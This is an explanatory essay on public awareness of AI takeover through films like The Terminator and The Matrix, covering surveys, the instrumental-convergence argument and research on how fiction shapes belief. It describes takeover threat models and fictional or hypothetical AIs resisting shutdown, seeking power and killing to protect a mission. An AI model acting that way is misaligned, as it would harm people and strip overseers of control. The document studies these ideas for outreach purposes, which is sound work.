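# Does the public already know about AI takeover from science fiction, and what does that mean for explaining AI safety?

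## The claim that everyone has seen the films, and five things it could mean

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, with or without killing people. It is a stock plot of science fiction, best known from *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). Some prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also seriously worry about it. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent it, along with other harms from advanced AI. People who explain the field to outsiders, which is called outreach, have to guess how much their listeners already know. A common guess is that everyone has seen one of the films and so has at least a loose idea of machines taking over.

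In March 2023 two people disagreed publicly about that guess while discussing a study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make people aware of threats to humanity's survival. She had tested whether articles and videos about the dangers of AI change what Americans and Dutch people believe, and Otto Barten (2023) reported in *Paper Summary* that on average they did. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter on the summary thought the public no longer needed to hear about the danger. Most people, the commenter wrote, have an idea that robots could "gain sentience" and take over the world, with views running from "it's sci-fi" to "I just hope that happens after I'm dead". The commenter therefore thought outreach should tell them that a community of researchers is working on the problem, what progress it has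 made and what society should do.

Barten replied that the assumption was inaccurate. The Observatory had asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and more than 90% wrote nothing about AI, robots or anything similar, listing climate change, asteroid strikes and pandemics instead. The commenter found this interesting and a little surprising, having assumed that most people had seen or at least heard of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *I, Robot*, *Ex Machina* or *M3GAN*. The commenter added that people obviously dismiss the films as science fiction but are surely aware of them.

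Neither of them had said what "aware" meant.

### The danger and the argument for it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe on most accounts, but it need not cause human extinction. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a rough guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, and puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25%. It uses a slightly narrower definition of takeover, in which AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power by means other than honest trade. The paper calls itself low-effort and speculative, so the numbers deserve little weight. The distinction between takeover and extinction matters more, because Barten's question was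 only about extinction. A respondent who expected machines to rule over living humans had no reason to write "AI" on the list.

The shortest argument for expecting a real AI takeover has two steps. As skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it, people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same basic argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and adds that very powerful agents with problematic objectives might have incentives, by default, to disempower humans.

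Carlsmith's full version is longer. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six premises, all with a horizon of 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, whose goals fit what people want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
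4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost power altogether.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4, and the usual support for that premise is instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants for the sake of something else. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a few instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is staying switched on, since a machine cannot prove theorems, run a factory or win at chess once somebody has turned it off. Others are gaining power and resources, which help with nearly anything. A machine could pursue these goals without malice. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew because they discuss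 shutting it down and it judges that this would endanger the mission. Bostrom also put forward the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If this is right, we cannot assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind.

Philosophers dispute how far this goes. Thorstad grants that power would help with many goals, but says it does not follow that AI agents will pursue it at any cost. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents wanting power enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks its defenders have not shown this. He also argues that language models already understand such limits. When he asked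 GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power, but even without that evidence, the argument's defenders still have to show that AI agents would want power that strongly. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gets a more limited result than Bostrom's. He finds that rationality would bias even an agent with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less up to chance, and towards preserving its desires.

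The dispute matters for outreach because someone who gives takeover a low probability may never have heard the argument, or may have heard it but did not accept premise 4.

### What a prior is

The LessWrong commenter spoke of people's "prior probability". A prior is how likely a person thinks something is before hearing the next piece of evidence or argument. Priors matter because the same evidence takes different people to different places. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating, says that a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

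$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

Suppose one listener thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and another thinks there is a 15% chance. Those were roughly the most common answer and the median answer when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans in an earlier survey. Both listeners then learn of evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. The first listener's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%, and the second's rise from 15:85 to 150:85, or about 64%. If the films had raised the public's estimate from 1% to 15%, they would have helped outreach a great deal.

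Most people don't hold a belief that exact. The commenter meant a vague prior, a loose belief about AI takeover that a person holds before hearing any argument for it. The two attitudes in the comment differ in more than how likely they treat takeover as being. Someone who says "It's sci-fi" thinks it is unlikely. Someone who says "I just hope that happens after I'm dead" accepts that it will probably happen and shows no wish to do anything about it.

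### Five meanings

At least five different things could make it true that people "already know" about AI takeover.

| Meaning | The person ... | Evidence that bears on it | What outreach must supply if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | knows the idea when someone else mentions it | film audiences; questions about whether people have heard of it | the idea itself |
| Recall | brings up AI unprompted when asked what could end humanity | open questions, which people answer in their own words | reminders, and a link between "AI" and "extinction" |
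| Credence | gives takeover, or extinction by AI, some probability | closed questions, which name the danger and offer fixed answers | arguments and evidence |
| Picture | has an idea of what a takeover would look like and why it would happen | interviews; experiments on how people imagine AI | a believable mechanism |
| Priority | wants something done about it, compared with other problems | rankings of problems; support for policies; what people actually do | a reason to act now, and something to do |

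Film audiences are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who has seen the first two Terminator films dozens of times, points out in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that most people saw them once, 20 years ago, or know a few clips. To them, the films are about Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights, and that does take up most of the screen time. Such viewers may not remember the part about an AI system turning against its makers.

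Low recall is hard to interpret because people could leave AI off a list of three threats for different reasons. When Rethink Priorities put the open question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024, an estimated 9% named AI, compared with about 17% who had picked it from a list of threats in a 2023 YouGov poll. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations and calls both speculative. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it listed, or they may think of it but not say so because it might look silly. A reminder helps the first group, while the second needs to see that respectable people say it too. Recall also changes over time. The share of Americans naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in August 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, so Barten's "more than 90%" describes only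 the public of early 2023.

People often believe a threat is real without making it a priority. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities rightly asked 2,444 US adults separate questions about how much they worried about AI, how likely they thought extinction was, and which threats they ranked highest. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, was struck that more people call extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years than worry about AI a lot. He thought the second number should be at least as high as the first. But the second number could reasonably be lower, because fifty years is a long time and a person who feels powerless may prefer not to dwell on the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and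 find nothing in extinction stories that refers to their own lives. Both reasons can apply to people who already believe the risk is real.

Polls hardly cover how people picture AI takeover. The commenter assumed that people imagine robots gaining sentience, that is, coming to have feelings and experiences. The two-step argument doesn't depend on sentience, because a machine that feels nothing could still be powerful and have the wrong goals. But sentience seems to matter a good deal to how people think about AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) found in experiments that the idea of a sentient AI led people to see a mind in it more than the idea of an autonomous AI did, and also led them to see it as more autonomous. The effects on how much harm people expected were less consistent. The paper suggests that stories may feel more threatening when they combine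 sentience with autonomy or with human-like intelligence. If so, a listener may be afraid for a reason that has little to do with the argument, and may relax when an expert says that AI is not conscious.

### One listener, and two people talking past each other

Ruth is an invented listener, a nurse in her forties who saw *The Terminator* as a teenager. She immediately understands a friend's joke about Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the films. When asked for the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, she writes nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. She gives them probabilities of 10, 8 and 6 percent, and when somebody brings up AI, she gives it 5 percent. When asked how AI would cause extinction, she describes a robot that wakes up, resents its makers and raises an army. When asked what she wants the government to spend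 money on, she talks about hospital staffing.

Ruth readily recognizes the idea of an AI takeover when someone mentions it, but she doesn't recall it unprompted. She thinks the chance of it happening is well above negligible. She pictures it vividly but is wrong about what would cause it, and AI is not among her priorities.

The commenter would have counted Ruth as aware, and Barten, following the Observatory's rule, would have counted her as unaware. Both would have been right, because the commenter was talking about recognition and Barten had measured recall. But Barten then drew a conclusion about credence, reasoning that people who do not list AI either do not see a robot takeover as likely at all or expect it more than 100 years from now. Ruth is a counterexample, as is anyone who felt silly writing "robots" or who expects a takeover with survivors. The commenter based an outreach plan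 on the films' fame, but the plan requires much more than recognition. News of a research community and its policy proposals suits listeners who already find the danger believable and want to know what to do, whereas Ruth would conclude from it that serious people have organised against resentful robots.

She probably needs an explanation of the mechanism first. A reminder alone might get AI onto her list, but it would also bring the resentful robot to mind. She half regards that story as a joke, which would make it harder to persuade her that the probability is higher.

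The two sides also defined success differently. Georgiadis counted a message as effective if AI appeared on a participant's list or moved up it, or if the participant's percentage for extinction by AI rose. The commenter, who did not want to count frightening people as an achievement, proposed asking whether society should fund research to make AI systems safer. That question measures priority only loosely, since people can easily say yes on a survey without putting AI safety ahead of hospital staffing. A video could succeed by Georgiadis's measures without changing answers to the commenter's question. Conversely, Ruth might well agree that society should fund the research as a sensible precaution, without moving from 5%.

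## How many people have seen the films, and what the films show

The LessWrong commenter assumed that most people had seen, or at least heard of, one of the famous films about AI. Polls broadly support this for the United States and Britain, but they provide much less evidence of what viewers took from the films. The films spend only seconds of dialogue explaining why the machines turn on people, so they give viewers less information than one might expect.

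### Who has seen them

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 19% of Americans in 2016 had seen none of several AI films. The figure comes from CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), a telephone survey of 1,021 adults conducted between 5 and 9 February. The poll was not very serious. Interviewers also asked where people would take refuge from a robot army, and 14% preferred to welcome their new robot overlords. When asked to name the best film about artificial intelligence, 27% chose *I, Robot*, 18% chose *The Terminator*, and 28% chose one of five other films.

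At most four in five Americans had seen one of the seven films, counting everyone who didn't answer "none". That count includes the roughly 8% who neither picked a film nor said they had seen none, and people could have picked a film they knew only by reputation. The seven are also an odd test of whether people know about AI takeover, because only *I, Robot* and *The Terminator* contain one, and 45% of respondents picked one of those two. The other five, including *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*, contain no takeover, and *The Matrix* and *2001* do not appear in the results.

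In April 2023, 2,201 American adults rated 25 "films about AI" from very favourable to very unfavourable for Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023). Of these adults, 73% had an opinion of the Terminator series and 71% had one of the Matrix series. Men were more likely than women to have an opinion of *The Terminator* (82% against 65%), and only 56% of people aged 65 and over had one of *The Matrix*. These figures don't show how many people had seen the films, because people can have an opinion of a film they haven't watched. For example, 69% of respondents born in 1997 or later had an opinion of *M3GAN*, a horror film about a murderous robot doll, but probably far fewer had seen it, since it had reached cinemas only three months before.

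Most people in Britain have heard of the films. YouGov's ratings for the third quarter of 2025 give *The Terminator* 93% and *The Matrix* 84% on what appears to be its measure of fame, the share of people who have heard of something. The shares with a positive opinion were 64% and 55%. Later sequels are less famous, and YouGov gives *Terminator 3* 72%.

Recent survey data on *Alien* (1979), a science fiction hit from the same period as *The Terminator*, can help estimate how many people have seen the *Terminator* films. In October 2025, 63% of American adults had seen some version of *Alien* or another film in the series, according to YouGov's *Horror Movies* (2025). The figure was 46% among those under 30 and 74% among those aged 45 to 64. Younger Americans are also less likely to have seen *Jaws*. Gallup (2025) found in May 2025 that 88% of Americans aged 65 and over had seen it, but only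 53% of those aged 18 to 29. If viewing of the *Terminator* films is similar to that of the *Alien* series, roughly six in ten American adults have seen at least one, including a little under half of those under 30. This is a guess by analogy, but it is better than assuming that everyone has seen them.

### What viewers remember

Many people recognise the catchphrase "I'll be back." Early in 2020, 85% of 2,200 American adults matched it to *The Terminator*, according to Morning Consult's *Quotes From ‘Wizard of Oz,’ ‘Terminator’ Have Staying Power With Audiences* (2020). Adults under 30 did worse on this line, as they did on most of the others. In a poll of 2,000 Britons reported in the Daily Mail's *Most Brits Don't Recognize Classic Film Quotes* (2026), 53% recognised the line. Part of the gap may be because the American poll let people choose the film from a set of options.

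Neither result bears much on AI. Schwarzenegger's character says "I'll be back" to a police officer at a front desk, and a person could know the line without having heard of Skynet. The British poll also tested "Hasta la vista, baby", from *Terminator 2*, which 31% recognised. The Daily Mail attributes it to "the robot assassin", but in that film the human resistance has reprogrammed him to protect a boy from a different robot assassin. If a journalist writing about the line can forget which side the robot was on, Yglesias is probably right that casual viewers forget the part about the defence computer.

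The explanation of why Skynet turns on humanity is also very short. *The Terminator* and its sequel each give it in a single passage of about fifty words, which skluug quotes.

### Skynet, the Matrix and HAL

The machines in the best-known films want different things, and people fare very differently under them.

| | Skynet (*The Terminator*, *Terminator 2*) | The machines (*The Matrix*) | HAL 9000 (*2001*) |
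|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Sees all people as a threat; in the sequel, fights back when its operators try to switch it off | Need people as a source of energy | Wants to complete the mission, which the crew's plan to disconnect it would endanger |
| How it gains power | The US military gives it control of strategic defence, and it starts a nuclear war | Win a war against the people who created them | Already runs the ship, because the mission's planners put it in charge |
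| How capable it is | Commands missiles and later armies of robots, but loses to human fighters | Run a simulated world that nearly everyone mistakes for reality | Controls doors, pods and life support, and reads lips; one astronaut outwits it |
| How people fare | Three billion die in the war, and machines hunt the survivors | Most live on as captives without knowing it; a few are free | Four of the five crew members die |

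In 2022, skluug checked the dialogue of the first two *Terminator* films and found no hatred in it. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, the operators panic and "try to pull the plug", and Skynet fights back. skluug concludes that the plot is one of instrumental convergence: Skynet kills people because they could stop it, which is more or less what AI safety researchers worry about. The usual complaint about *The Terminator*, however, is that its machines attack out of malice. Sam Harris, a podcast host, spoke in 2018 of a Hollywood scenario in which AIs become "spontaneously malicious". Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, was asked about the film on another podcast in 2021 and talked of stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity".

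skluug also takes issue with the journalist Dylan Matthews, whose Vox article arguing that an AI disaster won't look like *The Terminator* describes Skynet as something people built on purpose to slaughter other people. A reply under skluug's essay, evidently from Matthews, takes the correction well and admits to not having seen the film in a while.

skluug is right about malice, but the claim about instrumental convergence is a little generous. Bostrom's argument needs an agent with some further goal, and neither passage gives Skynet one. Skynet might have a goal that nobody mentions, or it might just want to live. Viewers of the second film will naturally assume that it wants to live, because it attacks right after becoming self-aware. The first film doesn't include the attempt to switch it off. HAL is a much better illustration, because it kills for the sake of its mission and stays perfectly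 polite.

The critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, skluug suggests, where the machine character Agent Smith makes a speech calling humanity a plague. Smith does loathe people, but the machines as a group keep billions of humans alive because they are useful, so even here the motive is mostly practical. People also survive the takeover in *The Matrix*, so the Existential Risk Observatory's question about extinction could easily miss this kind of takeover.

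*I, Robot*, the favourite in the CBS poll, deserves more attention than it gets in these arguments. Its central computer has instructions to protect people, decides that they are too dangerous to themselves to be left free, and sends robots to impose a curfew. It takes over because its goal differs slightly from what its makers wanted, not because it hates people or is fighting for its life.

Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* match both steps of the two-step argument, superior power and different goals. HAL matches only the second, since it never threatens anyone beyond one spacecraft. The *Terminator* films also show humans handing over power themselves, which Carlsmith's longer argument depends on and people seldom mention. The soldier in the first film says that people trusted the computers "to run it all", and in the second the military takes human decisions out of strategic defence.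 These lines briefly express Carlsmith's premise about strong incentives to build and use AI agents.

The films mostly leave out his third premise, about how hard aligned AI is to build. Skynet goes online, learns fast and turns out hostile, and nobody explains why engineers who wanted an obedient machine got a disobedient one. *I, Robot* at least explains that its computer interprets its orders too broadly. A viewer can come away from *The Terminator* knowing that a machine might turn on its makers, but not why that would be likely. The films also don't help answer Thorstad's doubt that AI agents would want power strongly enough, because a writer can simply give the machine whatever motive the story needs.

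### Where the films mislead

Time travel is the easiest difference between *The Terminator* and AI risk to set aside. skluug concedes that it is a large part of why serious people scorn the film. But somebody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* wants to know whether machines could exterminate humanity.

An AI doesn't need a robot body to be dangerous. HAL has only a ship, and Skynet does most of its killing with nuclear missiles before any robots fight. But robot armies are not absurd. Harris, who called malicious ones a cartoon fear, granted in the same conversation that some possible path leads to robot armies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence, has said that control of the military is a central example of influence. The films' robots therefore mislead mainly by suggesting that the danger would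 be different and milder without them.

The Terminator films also make the fight too evenly matched. Human soldiers with rifles and explosives hold out against Skynet for decades and eventually beat it. As skluug notes, the machines never do anything particularly clever, such as inventing a technology that leaves people helpless, presumably because there would be no film if people stood no chance. Real AI systems might or might not become capable enough to leave people helpless. If they did, skluug writes, "worse than Terminator" would be the accurate description.

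Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning on 29 August. Some AI safety researchers expect something that sudden. skluug considers the film fairly faithful to the scenario associated with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI takeover, in which a single system quickly becomes competent enough to endanger everyone. Others expect a slower loss of control. In one of Christiano's scenarios, as Matthews retells it, people come to rely on AI systems throughout society, those systems fail, and society breaks down while the machines can still influence what happens. That scenario has no single moment of awakening, so somebody who had learned from the films to watch for one might not notice anything wrong until late.

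Morning Consult's 2023 respondents were less ready to dismiss the films as science fiction than the LessWrong commenter assumed. 39% called the Terminator series' representation of AI very or somewhat realistic, 31% called it not too realistic or not realistic at all, and the rest had no opinion. About half of those aged 35 to 44 found it realistic, compared with about 30% of those aged 65 and over. The answers for *The Matrix* were nearly the same. It is hard to know which of the films' features respondents had in mind. They could have been rating a computer in charge of nuclear weapons or the bare idea that machines might turn hostile, or they could have been rating a cyborg who passes for human, which has less to do with AI takeover.

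### Pictures in the news, and friendly machines

People also come across AI outside the cinema. In a survey that Kelley and colleagues cite, 58% of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media, but the figure doesn't separate the three. Newspapers may also be a source of robot imagery. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on "every single article" about AI risk, and campaigners against clichéd pictures of AI similarly complain about glowing brains and outstretched robot hands.

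At least in serious newspapers, the complaint looks exaggerated. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues studied 818 images from 589 articles with AI in the headline or subtitle. The articles came from six German national newspapers and magazines, and covered 2019 and the year from November 2022. Three coders recorded what each image showed, and the dominant objects were human figures, not robots. The researchers found no significant mismatch between the pictures and the kind of AI the articles were about. They report similar results from Kong's 2019 study, in which people appeared in 72% of AI images in the New York Times and 85% of those in China Daily. But when one of those pictures showed an AI application, it was typically a humanoid robot.

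So newspaper readers mostly see pictures of people, and see robots when an editor wants to show the AI itself. Yudkowsky was talking about articles on AI risk, which are a small part of AI coverage and probably the part where editors are most tempted to use a picture of the Terminator. The German sample also leaves out tabloids and most of the internet, and the campaigners' own example is the results of a web search for "AI images".

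Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues know of only a few studies of how films and literature depict AI. Those studies are qualitative, so the researchers interpreted selected works and did not count how often each kind of machine appears. Claims about what people learn from Hollywood therefore rest largely on famous examples. Kelley and colleagues cite one such qualitative analysis, in which Cave and colleagues argue that popular English-language stories about AI tend towards "utopian or dystopian extremes".

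Audiences also know friendly AI characters well, though these are easy to forget in a discussion of AI takeover. Fortune (2023) includes Iron Man's helpful assistant J.A.R.V.I.S. and the gloomy Marvin of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* among the screen's AI characters, and a newsletter by Roberts (2020) recommends WALL-E, the gentle robot who helps people repair a ruined Earth. The most widely recognised line in the 2026 British poll, at 56%, came from *Star Wars*, whose two most famous robots are loyal and rather comic. Even *Terminator 2* has a machine as its hero. Someone who has watched all of these films has seen AI as a servant and friend at least as often as an exterminator, and which portrayal they recall may depend on who is asking.

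*WALL-E* also shows a takeover. The autopilot of the ship that carries the last humans has an old order never to return to Earth. When the captain decides to go home, the autopilot confines him to his quarters, and the passengers, comfortable in their floating chairs, don't notice.

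## How a story known to be invented can strengthen or weaken a belief

Everyone who watches *The Terminator* knows the story is invented, but psychology experiments have found that people take beliefs about the real world even from stories they know to be fiction. Most of these experiments used written stories about ordinary subjects such as crime and health, so they are only weak evidence about the effects of films about killer machines. They suggest several ways a film could make someone think AI takeover is more likely. There is less evidence on how a film could make someone think it is less likely.

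### Picturing the event and getting lost in the story

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can bring it to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether merely imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but didn't change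 their predictions of its record.

A film saves its viewers the effort of imagining. But either Carter or Ford could easily have won in 1976, whereas someone who can picture Skynet in detail may still be sure that nothing like it could happen. Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, attribute the direction of the effect to how easy the disease is to imagine. If the same holds for AI, films should make a war against robots seem likelier, but do little for Christiano's slower scenario, which offers little to picture. A listener who tries to imagine that scenario and fails might even think it less likely than before.

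Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied people who get lost in a story, a state they call transportation. Transported readers picture the scenes, feel for the characters and temporarily lose touch with facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock reasoned that such readers would argue with the story less. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving it takes effort.

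In their first experiment, 97 undergraduates read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. A bold notice said the story came from either a fiction magazine or a newspaper. Afterwards the students estimated how often fatal stabbings happen. The more absorbed readers gave higher estimates, averaging 11.35 against 10.26 for the less absorbed on an index built from two questions with eight options each. The fiction label had no effect on how absorbed people were, and almost none on their beliefs. The one exception was that, among readers who correctly remembered the label, the fiction group thought violence more common than the newspaper group did (11.55 against 10.37), the opposite of what we would expect if the label protected readers. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) also found no difference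 in how 1,742 people read stories introduced as true or as fictional.

The first experiment alone can't rule out that people who already feared violence were more easily absorbed. Green and Brock checked this with 50 participants whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier, and those beliefs didn't predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 participants, instructions that made readers less absorbed also weakened the story's effect on their beliefs. So absorption probably changes minds, at least when the story is realistic. The story of the murder in the mall was true. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green had 152 undergraduates read about a gay man's college fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. The film may therefore have less influence on the beliefs of viewers who find a time-travelling android ridiculous.

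### Learning false facts and forgetting the source

Stories can also teach people false information. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing information about the real world and later tested their general knowledge. If a story gave St Petersburg as the capital of Russia, some readers repeated the mistake on the test. They mostly knew that the answer had been in the story, but reading it there also made them more likely to think they had known it before reading the story.

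In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried to stop readers from picking up errors from stories. Warning students that the stories contained errors didn't help, and neither did making the stories easier to read, which was meant to leave readers more attention for spotting mistakes. Having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error did help, but about 5% of the errors they had spotted still turned up in their answers, according to Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*.

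These false facts were details that readers had little reason to question while following the plot. In *The Terminator*, by contrast, the takeover is the plot, and viewers know it is invented. They are more likely to absorb the film's background assumptions, such as the idea that a dangerous AI must be self-aware. These false assumptions would change how viewers imagine an AI takeover more than how likely they think it is.

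*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) examines how a story's effect on belief changes after people read it. Knowing that a claim comes from a story is a reason to discount it. If people forget the source sooner than the claim, they should discount it less and believe it more as time passes, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. General theories of persuasion predicted that the belief would weaken instead, because people usually don't hold on for long to claims they haven't thought through.

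The experiment had 81 participants, most of them recruited from psychology and education classes in Cologne. Fifty-eight read a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters make true claims and false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 read an unrelated story. On a nine-point scale, the false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points among readers tested immediately and by 0.61 points among those tested two weeks later. The readers' certainty had recovered by then.

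This is weaker evidence for a sleeper effect than the paper's title suggests. The gap between the effects of true and false claims widened by a statistically significant amount, from 0.34 to 0.76 points. But the effect of the false claims alone increased by 0.27 points, only about one and a half times the standard error, so that increase could easily be chance. Appel and Richter also acknowledge that they didn't test whether readers had forgotten the source. In Fazio and Marsh's (2008) *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, the older children repeated more of the errors even though they remembered the source better, which is a reason to doubt that forgetting is the whole explanation.

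Later studies don't suggest that stories' persuasive advantage over other messages grows with time. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies, nearly all about health, that compared a story with a non-story message such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 at follow-up, an average of 62 days later. This small advantage didn't reliably grow. For beliefs, as opposed to attitudes and intentions, they found no reliable advantage at either point. The comparison can't rule out a sleeper effect, since both kinds of message might have become more persuasive over time. But it gives little reason to expect that the effect of seeing *The Terminator* once in 1984 has grown since.

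Few people have seen only one film about machines, however. George Gerbner's cultivation theory predicts that, with long exposure, people's view of the world will come to match what they regularly see in the media. Its best-known evidence concerns television violence, and Appel and Richter cite many studies that link such violence to viewers' fear of becoming victims. These links are hard to interpret, because people who watch a lot of television differ from others in many ways, and frightened people may stay at home and watch more. The theory also suits crime better than AI takeover, because television shows crime every night, while people see films about AI takeover occasionally, alongside plenty of films with friendly robots.

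### Filing the danger under fiction

Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, argue that people usually keep fact and fiction apart. Daily life would be hard if people regularly confused the two. They suggest that people can work out that something is fictional from its content, remember where they came across it, or have a direct mental link between the memory and the idea of fiction. Such a link would let someone know that unicorns are fictional without remembering who told them so. Gander and colleagues think the link is necessary because memories of fact and fiction are otherwise much alike, with little difference in clarity or visual detail.

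Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people store facts from a story apart from their knowledge of the world. Green and Brock mention early work by Potts and Peterson (1985), which indicated that they do. They contrast it with Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in which readers seemed to absorb general claims that didn't depend on the story, even false ones such as that mental illness is contagious. In that experiment, people took longer to judge whether a statement was true if the story had given a false version of it. The two findings may be compatible. Viewers could remember Skynet as fictional while absorbing the general idea that a computer in charge of weapons might turn on its operators.

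For films to weaken belief in AI takeover, people would have to recognise the danger a researcher describes from a film and classify the researcher's claim as fiction too. This seems plausible, and the LessWrong commenter's "it's sci-fi" sounds like an example. But Gander and colleagues explain how people classify what they learned from fiction, not how they treat a serious claim that resembles it.

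People may also dismiss AI takeover because it sounds absurd, whether or not a film comes to mind. Yudkowsky calls this absurdity bias. He mentions it only in passing and gives no evidence for it, so it is best treated as a reasonable guess. It would also be hard to distinguish from dismissing the claim as fiction, because films are one reason the idea sounds absurd.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

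Yudkowsky's main argument about films, in his October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, concerns how people ought to reason. He had coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He writes that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first response was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He didn't think these people believed the films, and he notes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* story. But they would ask, "Didn't building a very smart AI lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if the war had happened on some other planet. He writes that the film "is not believed, but it is cognitively available", meaning that it comes to mind easily.

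He objects to this for several reasons. Writers choose plots that are fun to watch, and Bostrom, whom he quotes, asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. A writer also has to choose one course of events, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Films also influence which questions people ask. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* wants to know who will win the war, and may never ask what kinds of artificial mind are possible.

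Yudkowsky also makes the point in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. He treats the plot of *The Matrix*, with people kept in capsules, as so specific that its odds start at about 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>. It would take 98 bits to bring the odds up to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and seven more to bring the probability to 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to make the idea worth considering, and someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" is considering it without that evidence.

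Under Bayes' rule, a film is evidence for its plot only if people would be more likely to make the film in a world where the plot was going to come true. The makers of *The Terminator* would presumably have written much the same script in 1984 whether or not AI was going to be dangerous decades later, so the film shouldn't change how likely a viewer thinks that danger is. For the same reason, people who dismiss the danger shouldn't count its resemblance to the film as evidence against it. Yudkowsky writes mostly about people who use films as a starting point, but he also remarks that anyone who wanted to corrupt the debate would do well to make everyone begin by refuting *Terminator*.

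The argument has limits. Some writers know a lot about their subject, and Yudkowsky grants that an author's choices can be some evidence if they reflect the author's honest forecast. A film can also contain a good argument, as *2001* arguably does when HAL kills to protect its mission, and viewers can judge that argument on its merits. A scenario that copies a film in every detail is improbable because it has so many details, not because it was in a film.

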